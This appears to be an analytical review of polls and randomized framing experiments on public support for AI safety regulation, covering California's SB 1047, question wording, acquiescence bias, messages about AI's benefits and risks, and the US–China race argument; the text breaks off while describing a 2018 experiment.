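In 2024, groups for and against California's SB 1047 promoted polls in which support for the bill ranged from 28% to 78%. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. Opponents said it would drive AI companies and jobs out of the state, so progress in this debate meant innovation and economic growth. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

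### Four polls on one bill

The earliest of the four polls below, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), summarized the case for and against the bill. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported a poll by the firm Bold Decision. YouGov then ran the *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) for Economic Security Project Action, a group that supported the bill. The last poll was the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The institute wrote its questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI.

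| Poll | Respondents | What the question described | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines, bureaucracy and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Safety tests and the disasters they could prevent | 78% | 12% |
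| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

People in the August poll first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs. They then read that the bill could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't follow "orders from state bureaucrats", and that "burdensome regulations" like this one might drive companies away. The question didn't explain what the rules were for. Rosenblatt also wrote that voters "express great concern" that such laws may hamper innovation. That concern appeared in the wording of the questionnaire, but none of the five questions in the memo asked voters whether they shared it.

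The YouGov question was lopsided in the other direction. It mentioned biological weapons and a shutdown of the power grid, and gave no drawbacks.

These four polls also differed in their dates, samples and answer options, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording. But if the three California polls all measured the same opinion accurately, support for the bill halved between July and August, then doubled by mid-September. That is hard to believe, so the wording probably explains most of the gap. The polls' margins of error, about 3 to 5 points, cover sampling error but not the effects of wording. Fox News warns readers of its own polls that question wording and order can also influence results.

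Mentioning a cost doesn't seem to be enough to end majority support. Respondents to the July question also heard warnings about lost innovation, red tape and companies leaving the state, and 59% still supported the bill. The August question differed in that respondents heard only about costs.

The two polls that presented both sides' arguments are more credible because of Ball's involvement. The institute had described the opponents' case mainly as a trade-off. In the question it wrote with Ball, their case was instead that the bill could concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), which they considered essential for innovation and even for safety research. By this argument, the bill could harm both progress and safety rather than trade one for the other. Support was about the same as in July, so the institute's earlier wording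 probably hadn't biased the result much.

Agreement with the bill's supporters fell as the September poll went on. After reading more arguments, 54% of respondents agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the poll named prominent people and groups on each side, 48% agreed more with the supporters and 33% with the opponents. These questions asked which side people agreed with more, so they aren't strictly comparable with a question about support for the bill.

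For each of these polls, the pollster or a promoter had a stake in the result. The American Prospect reported that, just before the final votes, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll showing more opposition than support. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the California Chamber of Commerce among the bill's opponents. The director of Economic Security California Action used the YouGov results to argue for regulation. The AI Policy Institute says it was founded to advocate oversight and that the field lacks an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion".

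A sponsor's interest in a poll's result is a good reason to check how the question was worded, though it doesn't make the result wrong. For example, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) announced that 56% of respondents in one California district opposed their congressman's efforts to "weaken" the state's AI laws. A supporter of a single national standard would describe the same proposal very differently.

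### People who aren't sure

Some of the differences between polls disappear once we account for people without an opinion. In July, the AI Policy Institute asked the same 1,000 people about SB 1047 in several ways:

| Question | Yes | No | Not sure | Yes, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support the bill? | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Should your representatives vote for it? | 47% | 15% | 38% | 76% |
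| Should Newsom sign it? | 52% | 14% | 34% | 79% |

Support for the bill was 59%, but fewer than half of respondents wanted their representatives to pass it. The balance between supporters and opponents hardly changed between the two questions, though more people were unsure what a politician should do. An advocate could accurately cite the first figure and a critic the second.

YouGov also asked whether Newsom should sign the bill, without offering "not sure" as an option, and 80% said yes. In the July poll, support was 52% overall and 79% among people who chose a side. The similarity between 79% and 80% is partly luck, since the two polls described the bill differently to different groups of people. It still suggests that the lack of a "not sure" option accounts for much of the gap between 52% and 80%.

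Leaving out a "not sure" option can also make people seem to have opinions they don't hold. In the July survey, the only answers offered on SB 1047 were that it was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. Almost everyone answered, and 60% said "just right". Yet 38% of the same people had said they weren't sure how their representatives should vote. Many of them presumably chose the middle option because it was the safest guess, so it would be wrong to report them as satisfied with the details of the bill.

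In August, even after excluding the 26% who said they were neutral, only 38% of the rest supported the bill, about half the share in July.

### Adding a cost to the same question

The polls on SB 1047 differed from one another in many words at once. An early 2026 survey of 2,036 people by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, came closer to isolating the effect of mentioning a trade-off. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* describes the survey's three stages. Respondents first rated the importance of 20 principles for a good future with AI, then considered principles presented with a trade-off, and finally chose between competing positions.

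Mentioning the costs seemed to make little difference to support for the most popular principles. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 86% rated verification, meaning checks that AI meets safety standards, as important "even if it slows innovation". For holding companies accountable for harm, 87% rated it as important "even if this creates liability risks for companies". Fathom writes that support "barely moved".

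The 86% and 87% may hide some changes in opinion, however, because they combine "very important" with weaker answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 65% first called verification very important and 21% somewhat important, and that the clause changed these to 45% and 41%. The total would be 86% both times, even though many people's support had weakened.

The same people also answered both versions, so anyone who wanted to seem consistent had a reason to repeat their first rating. A randomized comparison would avoid this problem because each person would answer only one version.

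The accountability clause is also a weak test, because its supposed downside, exposing companies to liability, is more or less what holding them accountable for harm means. People who want accountability may see liability as a benefit. Slower innovation is more of a sacrifice, at least for people who want AI to develop quickly.

Support was less firm when respondents had to choose between two ways of protecting people. In the first stage, 90% called child safety very important. But Fathom reports that the public split over whether companies should verify that products are safe for children before launch or be allowed to launch faster and monitor them afterward. Someone can care a lot about child safety and still think monitoring is good enough.

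Support fell most clearly when the trade-off was giving up control of AI rather than slowing innovation. Axios reports that support for international cooperation dropped from 47% to 34% when cooperation would require the United States to cede control. The 47% probably included people who had imagined cooperation in which the United States kept control, so the 13-point drop isn't purely an effect of wording.

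Cooperation did better in the either/or stage, where 49% of respondents chose international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and 41% chose to have the United States keep full control of its own AI. A critic of cooperation who cites only the 34% would wrongly suggest that most Americans prefer national control to cooperation.

Answers also depend on whether a question presents a cost as a fact or as a claim by opponents. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about working with other countries on shared safety standards (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The question included supporters' arguments and opponents' fears of foreign influence over American companies and slower progress. Support was 55%. Respondents could dismiss the opponents' claims as exaggerated, whereas people who read in the other survey that cooperation would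 require giving up control had to take that cost as given. The two surveys asked about different forms of cooperation, so this difference in wording can explain only part of the 21-point gap.

Fathom's sample may have been unusually keen on AI. In its survey, 40% were excited about AI, 23% were concerned and 35% felt both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that a similar share, 37%, were equally concerned and excited in June, but 52% were more concerned and only 9% were more excited. Opinion is unlikely to have reversed in the five months between the surveys. Fathom found that the heaviest users of AI were the most willing to trade governance for speed, so a sample with too many enthusiasts would probably understate support for oversight.

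Fathom also has an interest in the subject. Its *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* presents the survey as a guide for lawmakers and notes that states were considering bills on independent verification, one of the ideas Fathom had tested.

### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% "depending on how the question is framed". The paper is based on the June survey of 1,007 likely voters, which included eight ways of asking about oversight.

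| Question | For oversight | Against | Argument against oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | None |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | Companies need to innovate quickly |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Red tape, slower innovation |
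| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | None |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% | Companies understand AI best |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Too much government influence, slower AI development |

The questions are about different policies, so the 19-point range isn't a framing effect. For example, a voter who wants companies to test their models but doesn't want government experts to do it would support the bill in the second row and oppose the testing in the last row.

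The alternatives differ too. Mandatory standards won 78% against an option with no regulatory requirements for AI systems and all responsibility for illegal activity placed on users. Voluntary review is a more attractive alternative, so it isn't surprising that fewer people chose required review over it. The high figure seems repeatable. In the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, another poll with the same kind of choice, 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation.

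Average support was only slightly lower in the five questions that mentioned slower progress or the need for speed (66%) than in the other three (68%). This comparison can't show how these arguments affected support, because the policies differed, but it gives no sign that the arguments explain the range in support across the questions.

*The AI Safety Majority* overstates how rigorously it tested support for regulation. It says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of the question that produced the 78% figure contains no argument against safety standards. The 71% support for the testing bill is better evidence that support survives the usual objections, because that question included opponents' worries about innovation and government control.

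### When only the alternative changes

Two other sets of questions in the June survey kept the policy the same but changed the alternative. One set was about banning new data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI, in the respondent's community. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred the ban, but only 38% chose the identically described ban when the data center's AI systems were subject to guardrails.

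The other set asked about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, with only trivial differences in how the ban was worded. Here the change was much larger:

| Policy | Support when the alternative was no rules | Support when the alternative was guardrails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on local data centers | 57% | 38% | −19 points |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 63% | 21% | −42 points |

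A campaigner for a ban could therefore say that voters favor it by 63% to 17%, and an opponent could say that they reject it by 66% to 21%.

The same people appear to have answered every version of these questions, since the detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) list all 1,007 respondents under each version. This seems to conflict with the institute's methodology note, which says that several subjects were tested in "split-sample experiments", where randomly assigned groups see different versions. The eight questions on oversight also appear to have gone to everyone, since none has the mark that the published questionnaire uses for items only some respondents saw.

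The same people answered each version of the question, so some of them must have chosen differently when the alternative changed. At least 19% preferred banning data centers to having unregulated ones but didn't choose the ban when guardrails were an option. For the ban on more powerful AI, the figure is at least 42%.

These voters may not have changed their minds. Like the Britons who accepted nuclear power only as a way to limit climate change, they may have had a favorite option that one of the questions left out. The comparison measures how people rank three policies, so it doesn't show that adding the word "guardrails" made data centers more appealing in themselves.

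The order of the questions may still have affected the answers. A voter who has just rejected a data center with no rules may find the regulated one more reasonable by contrast. Randomly assigning each person to one pairing would have removed this problem, but it wouldn't have shown how any individual ranks the options.

In the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), a local data center with guardrails got 47% against a ban, with 15% unsure, and 73% against a data center without rules. The paper's claim that a local data center gets "majority support once safety guardrails are attached" therefore holds only for the second comparison. The guardrails could also include worker retraining and other job protections, so the result can't show how much of the appeal came from safety.

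A question that stated no alternative produced about the same result as the harsher pairing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that 61% of Americans opposed a data center near their home, in a survey that began a few days after the institute's. Many people may assume that a data center will come with few rules unless they hear otherwise, or they may care more about noise and electricity than about AI regulation. If the second explanation is right, promising AI guardrails would help a company in a real local dispute less than the 19-point difference implies.

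### When people can say yes to everything

The highest figures in the June survey came from statements that people could only agree or disagree with. Among likely voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Support was lower, from 55% to 71%, for eight proposals that the survey presented with arguments on both sides.

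An off switch may be more popular than the other proposals, but the figures may also reflect acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with statements. One statement, which 84% agreed with, had the further problem of combining two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. People who believed only one of these had no good answer.

A pollster can measure the bias toward agreeing by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 85% of the first group agree that the government should require safety tests, and 30% of the second agree that it should let companies release AI without them. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they got. The institute worded its statements in only one direction, so the size of the bias is unknown.

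Agreeing with two statements isn't always a sign of bias. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both, and it is sensible to expect both.

In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, respondents rated the importance of each goal, so they could give high priority to both and didn't have to agree with a statement. Roughly 8 in 10 adults gave high priority to human control and half gave it to innovation, which suggests that control matters to more people even when they don't have to choose.

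The gap depends on which kind of progress the question mentions. Ortutay and Sanders report that most adults in the same poll also rated growing the US economy as highly important. A question that weighed human control against economic growth might therefore show a smaller gap than one that weighed it against "technological innovation", even though politicians often use the two phrases to make the same argument.

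## Do messages about AI's benefits, risks or both change support for oversight?

Several research teams have asked all their participants the same question about AI but randomly varied what they read first. Most of the messages present AI itself as promising or dangerous. Few include a claim about whether rules slow progress, so most of these experiments test only part of a trade-off frame.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman et al., 2021) reports an early experiment with one-sentence messages. Some people in a national survey read that AI might solve many of the world's problems, and others read that it might bring about the end of humanity. Afterwards, 59% of the first group and 55% of the second supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who had read neither sentence. Some participants also saw pictures, including menacing AIs from films, but the pictures didn't change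 opinion by themselves. The questions were about developing, funding and banning AI. A ban is an extreme kind of government control, so the answers are a poor guide to support for testing or audits.

### A news article about benefits or risks

In May 2024, Toby Bolsen, who had worked on the nanotube experiments with James Druckman, surveyed 3,165 Americans with Risa Palm and Justin Kingsland to test much longer messages. Some participants read a mock news article of just over 400 words, either favorable or unfavorable to AI. The favorable article described progress as bringing better health care, more efficient work, safer streets and teaching tailored to each student. The unfavorable one covered the same subjects and warned, for instance, that students might no longer learn to write. A control group read only a brief definition of AI. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how important it was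 for the federal government to regulate AI's further development.

The risk article raised the average rating by 0.21 points, and the benefits article did not lower it by a statistically significant amount. The risk article also added 0.31 points to agreement that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before they release more applications, which is close to a demand for testing before release. The benefits article again had no detectable effect.

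The benefits article did improve participants' views of AI, raising their ratings of its effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40 points. The risk article lowered those ratings by 0.80 points. Support for developing AI moved in the same directions, but the size of the changes is doubtful because the published text gives identical coefficients, +0.24 and −0.67, for this question and for another about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. This looks like a copying error.

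The benefits article may still have reduced support for regulation a little. The p-value for the risk article's effect (0.008) implies a margin of error of about 0.16 points. The benefits group was nearly the same size, so its average could have fallen by up to about 0.16 points without the change being statistically significant. A fall of that size would be three-quarters as large as the rise the risk article caused.

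The comparison with the control group has another weakness. The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so this rule removed no one from it. The analysis included 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. If the three groups started out the same size, about a third of the people assigned an article are missing from the analysis. Those who remained may have cared more about AI, or about regulating it, before they read anything. This could distort either article's estimated effect, though it should matter less when comparing the two articles with each other.

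### Messages about AI and the environment

In the summary of *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report that positive messages lowered support for environmental regulation. The study treated progress as saving energy and cutting emissions. This environmental focus may explain why the result seems to contradict Palm and colleagues.

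Researchers divided 2,142 Americans into a control group and four groups that each read a short text. Two of the texts explained that AI could help cut energy use and emissions in American buildings. The other two warned that AI might use as much electricity as a country. One text of each kind cited scientific work and the other cited a news report. Participants then used a scale from −100 to 100 to say whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation. The control group averaged 42, so people leaned toward stricter rules even without reading a text.

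The positive texts lowered that average by 4.2 points, with a margin of error of 5.6, and the negative texts raised it by 5.4, with a margin of 5.5. Neither change is statistically significant by the usual test, though the second comes very close. Brodeur and colleagues had planned in advance to use a more lenient test that checks only for a change in the predicted direction. By that test, the increase from the negative texts is significant (p = 0.027), but the decrease from the positive texts is still not (p = 0.069).

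One version of the positive text did pass. The version citing a news report lowered support for regulation by 6.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the version citing scientists. But that difference could easily be due to chance, and the source of a message made almost no difference elsewhere in the study. The combined figure of −4.2 is therefore the better estimate, and the summary's statement is stronger than the evidence supports.

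The two studies' results differ little when put on a common scale. Palm and colleagues' risk article raised support for regulation by 3.5% of the full range of possible answers. On the same scale, the negative environmental texts raised it by 2.7% and the positive ones lowered it by 2.1%, each with a margin of error of almost 3%. Palm and colleagues could not have detected a fall as small as 2.1% after their benefits article.

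Some messages changed beliefs about AI more than others, which may explain the rest. In the environmental experiment, the positive texts raised people's rating of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and support for regulation fell by about a fifth as much. The negative texts lowered the rating by 29.4 points, and support for regulation rose by about a fifth as much.

Palm and colleagues' article on AI's risks lowered ratings of AI's effects by 0.80 points and raised support for regulation by about 0.2 points. Their article on AI's benefits improved the ratings by only 0.40 points. If support for regulation had changed in the same proportion, it would have fallen by about 0.1 points, which their survey could easily have missed. This calculation assumes that the messages worked mainly by changing beliefs about AI, an assumption neither team tested.

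The positive environmental texts also explained that AI would save far more energy if governments combined it with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Readers could have taken this as a reason for more government action, so a text that only praised AI might have lowered support for regulation further.

### Statements from an imaginary politician

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, used a much larger sample and included a group that read both sides. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, when the main parties' leaders rarely mentioned AI. A control group read no message, and everyone else read one of three short statements about automation and AI by a fictional politician. In these statements, progress meant higher productivity, new jobs and a place at the forefront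 of technology.

The optimistic statement promised all of these and pledged policies to promote AI. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, with the gains going to "tech tycoons", and pledged to protect workers. The balanced statement called AI's effects uncertain, listed both the hopes and the dangers, and pledged both to promote AI and to protect workers.

Participants then answered a yes-or-no question about whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64% said yes. The next table shows how much each statement changed that share, in percentage points.

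| Where | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three countries | −2.6 | +6.7 | +4.0 |
| United States | −5.7 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Germany | −2.4 | +2.7 | +0.3 |
| Italy | +0.4 | +10.8 | +8.5 |

The margin of error is about 2.4 points for the combined figures and 4 for each country. The fall after the optimistic statement is the least certain of the combined results. It is significant after adjustment for age, education, job and other characteristics (p = 0.033), but not in a simpler test without them (p = 0.095). No statement had a significant effect in Germany.

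Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences between countries. But the balanced statement's effect was 8.2 points larger in Italy than in Germany, with a margin of error of about 6 points, which is hard to attribute to chance even allowing for the number of possible comparisons. The average effect of +4.0 points therefore describes none of the three countries well, and it isn't a reliable guide for campaigners in Germany or the United States.

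People who answered yes to this question didn't necessarily support oversight, because a politician can also intervene by subsidizing AI. The optimistic statement pledged policies to promote the technology, so some people it persuaded may have said yes for that reason. If so, the statement hurt support for oversight more than the results suggest. Some of the additional people who said yes after the balanced statement may also have wanted subsidies, so that rise may overstate the gain in support for oversight.

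The optimistic statement apparently gave many people a new argument without changing their answer. The share whose written reasons included arguments favorable to markets or to AI rose by 8.3 points, but the share who wanted politicians to intervene fell by only 2.6 points. After the pessimistic statement, the share who mentioned lost jobs in their reasons rose by 12.1 points.

The statements also didn't divide people further along existing lines, unlike the balanced information about nanotechnology in Dan Kahan's study. The fall in demand for intervention after the optimistic statement came from people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. The other two statements raised concern about lost jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic. Political ideology made no significant difference. This may be partly because the statements came from a fictitious politician without a party, so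 people couldn't respond along party lines.

### Why risks seem to change opinion more than benefits

Bad news had a larger estimated effect than good news in all four experiments, at least where both figures are available. The evidence for a real difference is weaker than this consistency suggests. In the three-country experiment, the pessimistic statement's effect was 4.1 points larger than the optimistic statement's, but the margin of error on that difference is also about 4.1 points. In the environmental experiment, the difference was 1.2 points on the 200-point scale, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

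Limited room for change can't explain the pattern. With 64% of the control group in favor of intervention, a pessimistic message could raise support by at most 36 percentage points, while an optimistic one could lower it by up to 64. In the environmental experiment, there was also more room below the control group's average than above it.

A more likely reason is that people who hear about a danger have a direct reason to want protection, but hearing about a benefit doesn't directly give them a reason to refuse it. Someone who learns that AI can diagnose cancer may become more enthusiastic about AI and still want a regulator to check the diagnoses. They would turn against the regulator only if they also thought the checks would hold back the benefit. In the weighted sum from the second section, the message improves their view of AI but doesn't change their view of how the rule affects progress.

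The effects on other policies support this explanation. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the positive texts raised support for government funding of AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, while the negative texts lowered it by 6.3. In the three-country experiment, the optimistic statement raised support for tax credits and subsidies for innovation by 3.3 points. Good news about AI seems to increase support for promoting it more than it increases opposition to rules. However, the heating and cooling result could also be due to the texts' subject matter, because the positive texts and the subsidy were both about energy in buildings, whereas the negative texts were about AI in general.

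Messages about AI's progress can also increase trust in AI without any sign that people want fewer rules. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read a news-style article, and those who read about progress trusted AI more than those who read about risk. In the second, 868 people talked to a chatbot, and the progress framing increased trust indirectly, by making them less afraid. Trust and fear are not the same as opinions about oversight, though the affect heuristic would predict that people who fear AI less also see less need for protection.

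If this account is right, the experiments underestimate how much a trade-off frame could reduce support for oversight. People told that AI will cure diseases can still want both cures and tests, unless they are also told that tests will delay the cures. The optimistic statement hinted at such a conflict by warning against stopping technology "because of misplaced fears", and in the United States it lowered demand for intervention by 5.7 points. An explicit claim about delay might lower it by more if people believe the claim. It might have less effect if they doubt it or, like many Americans in recent polls, would welcome the delay.

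### Promising to promote AI and protect people

The balanced statement is the closest these experiments come to a complementarity frame. In it, a politician pledges to promote AI and to protect workers from it, as parts of one policy. This is the weak version of the frame, which Kamala Harris also used in her speech in London. The politician never argues that protecting workers would help AI advance, so the statement doesn't test the strong version.

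The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points relative to the control group, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points, a 6.6-point difference between the two.

However, something other than the promise of both may have raised demand. The balanced statement also warned of profits for tech tycoons, lost jobs and worse work, and the pessimistic statement, which gave the same warnings without the good news, raised demand by 6.7 points. The optimistic and pessimistic effects average about +2 points, and the balanced statement's effect was 2 points higher, with a margin of about 2.2. People may have added up the good and bad news, perhaps giving the bad news slightly more weight. No group read the balanced description of AI without the promises, or with a promise of protection alone, so the experiment can't isolate what the promise of both contributed.

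The balanced statement raised support more than the pessimistic one on a measure closer to oversight. Participants could choose any number of policies from a list of nine, and Battiston and colleagues combined two of these as constraints on big technology companies: stronger regulation of AI and social media, mainly to protect privacy and personal data, and breaking up monopolies. The balanced statement raised support for these constraints by 5.6 points in the United States, 3.5 in Germany and 3.0 in Italy, compared with 3.0, 1.0 and 2.2 for the pessimistic statement.

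The balanced statement's promise to promote AI doesn't seem to have reduced support for regulation. The statement apparently increased that support, and it also raised support for innovation subsidies by 3.6 points across the three countries.

These results call for some caution because reading any of the statements, even the optimistic one, tended to raise support for regulation, redistribution and education, which is odd if the content of the statements caused the increase. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and some quit at that point, especially younger and less educated people. Those who stayed may have been more inclined to choose more policies from a list. Battiston and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education, income and other characteristics, and their main results held, but reweighting can't correct for differences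 in patience if the study didn't measure it.

### Support for rules and willingness to act

After the questions about policy, participants could say whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. One asked politicians to promote AI, one to protect workers from it, and one to do both. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The table shows how each statement changed the share willing to sign, in percentage points.

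| Petition | After optimistic statement | After pessimistic statement | After balanced statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote AI | −1.3 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| Protect workers | −2.3 | +0.9 | −1.4 |
| Do both | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Any petition | −3.0 | +0.8 | −3.5 |

The balanced statement increased the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene but reduced the share willing to sign a petition about it. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes people less ready to mobilize, which helps explain why parties had said so little about AI.

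The result is less discouraging for supporters of oversight than it sounds, because nearly all of the fall after the balanced statement came from the petition to promote AI. Total willingness to sign one of the two petitions asking for protection hardly changed. It fell by 1.4 points for one and rose by 1.3 for the other, and neither change was significant. The optimistic statement, by contrast, significantly reduced willingness to sign the petition about protecting workers.

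The United States is a partial exception. There, the balanced statement lowered willingness to sign the worker petition by 4.4 points and raised willingness to sign the petition to do both by only 2.7 points, which was not a significant increase. The politician's evenhandedness may have reassured some Americans who would otherwise have signed a petition for protection, or made them less sure what they wanted.

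About 3% of the sample signed a petition on the website, far fewer than had said they would. Of those signatures, 52% were for the petition to both protect workers and promote AI, 36% for the one to protect workers and 12% for the one to promote AI. The signatures show that the complementary position can attract people who act, but not which message worked best, because the website didn't record which statement each signer had read. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention the most, but did not significantly increase willingness to sign any of the petitions.

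### Which dangers get people to act

Some campaigners have asked which of AI's dangers they should talk about, without asking about its benefits. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about human extinction did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

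A message can come last in this kind of ranking and still be effective. Suppose the message about jobs would raise support for safety testing by 8 points and the one about extinction by 6. The extinction message would rank lower but still be worth using, particularly for a law that deals with loss of control over AI and has nothing to do with jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and didn't ask about support for oversight, so their results show which messages people find most compelling but not how any of them affects opinion.

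Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, proposed message experiments with eight groups each in a funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In March 2026 it reported a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14.

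Extinction motivated people least in both studies, but jobs came first in the American study and well behind environmental harm in the British one. The American study included no messages about the environment, and it relied on people's judgment of which messages were compelling, which may be a poor guide to what would make them act. More than a quarter of the British participants went on to sign a real petition for regulating AI, but without the rate for each group, it is unclear which harm persuaded them.

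Neither study shows which message would most increase support for a safety rule. The three-country experiment showed that willingness to act and support for oversight don't always change together. Someone who reads about how much water a data center needs may sign a petition against the data center without wanting anyone to test AI models.

The largest American program of message testing is described in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), but most of its messages were about bias in AI and who should be responsible for preventing it. The research included 8,255 people, of whom 7,867 took part in randomized survey experiments. One message comes close to the strong version of complementarity, saying that AI can serve the public good only if companies develop it properly and calling for stricter rules on the data they use.

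The researchers asked about support for policies, including independent audits and a right to sue companies for harm. But the effects charted in the methods supplement are on people's understanding of AI, such as whether they realize that biased systems can cause harm. FrameWorks Institute recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. That may be good advice, but evidence that people understand bias better doesn't show that they support rules more.

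### The missing comparison

None of the AI experiments reviewed here randomly assigned some people to read that safety rules slow AI's progress and others to read that they help it. Such a comparison would test the trade-off frame against the strong version of the complementarity frame. Messages about a race with China make the trade-off more explicit, but they also add a foreign threat.

The closest substitute for a direct test of the trade-off framing is the comparison between the optimistic and balanced statements. The optimistic statement suggested that fear could stop progress, while the balanced one promised both progress and protection. Demand for intervention was 6.6 points higher after the balanced statement, with a margin of about 2.5. But the statements also described AI's effects differently and promised different policies. A more direct test would have a politician describe the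 same hopes and dangers each time, then say either that a testing law would delay the benefits or that it would bring them sooner. The gap might be much smaller, or it could be larger because the claim would be about the law itself.

The effects that did appear were measured minutes after people read the three statements. A follow-up about two months later found no effect of the statements on people's policy preferences.

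## Does the prospect of losing to China weaken support for AI safety rules?

In the debate about China, "progress" means a national lead in technology. Messages about China differ from other trade-off frames because the downside they describe is partly a safety risk. Saying that a rule would slow innovation implies that new products will come later, while saying that it would let China take the lead implies that a rival government may end up with the most powerful AI, which many people find dangerous in itself.

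The invented woman from the second section rated a testing rule +4 on safety and −3 on progress. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, she supported it with a total of 1.9. Suppose she comes to believe that the rule would hand China the lead and make the world more dangerous, so that her safety rating falls to +1. Nothing else changes:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2

She now opposes the rule, although she cares as much about safety as before. To oppose it for this reason, she has to believe that the rule would slow American companies a lot, that Chinese companies wouldn't slow down too, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than whatever the rule prevents. If she doubts any of these, the argument is much weaker.

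### How the argument reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan made "global dominance" the goal and called for removing regulatory barriers. That year, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites his remark as an example of what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice".

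Politicians have also used the race to justify government controls. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition. It called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and more military spending on AI. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips the following year. A voter who fears China may therefore want fewer rules for American companies but more rules about what they can sell abroad.

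Transformer's article is critical of the race story, and the publication discloses that its main funder is a foundation focused on global catastrophic risk.

### An experiment from 2018

In 2018, well before most voters had used a chatbot, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about the AI race with China in a YouGov survey of 2,000 Americans. The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based at Oxford, published the results in January 2019, and its *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment.

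Everyone, including the control group, first read that an AI arms race was beginning and that both countries were spending billions of dollars on AI for weapons, surveillance and propaganda. The control group read nothing more. The other three groups each read one message:

- The nationalist message argued that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
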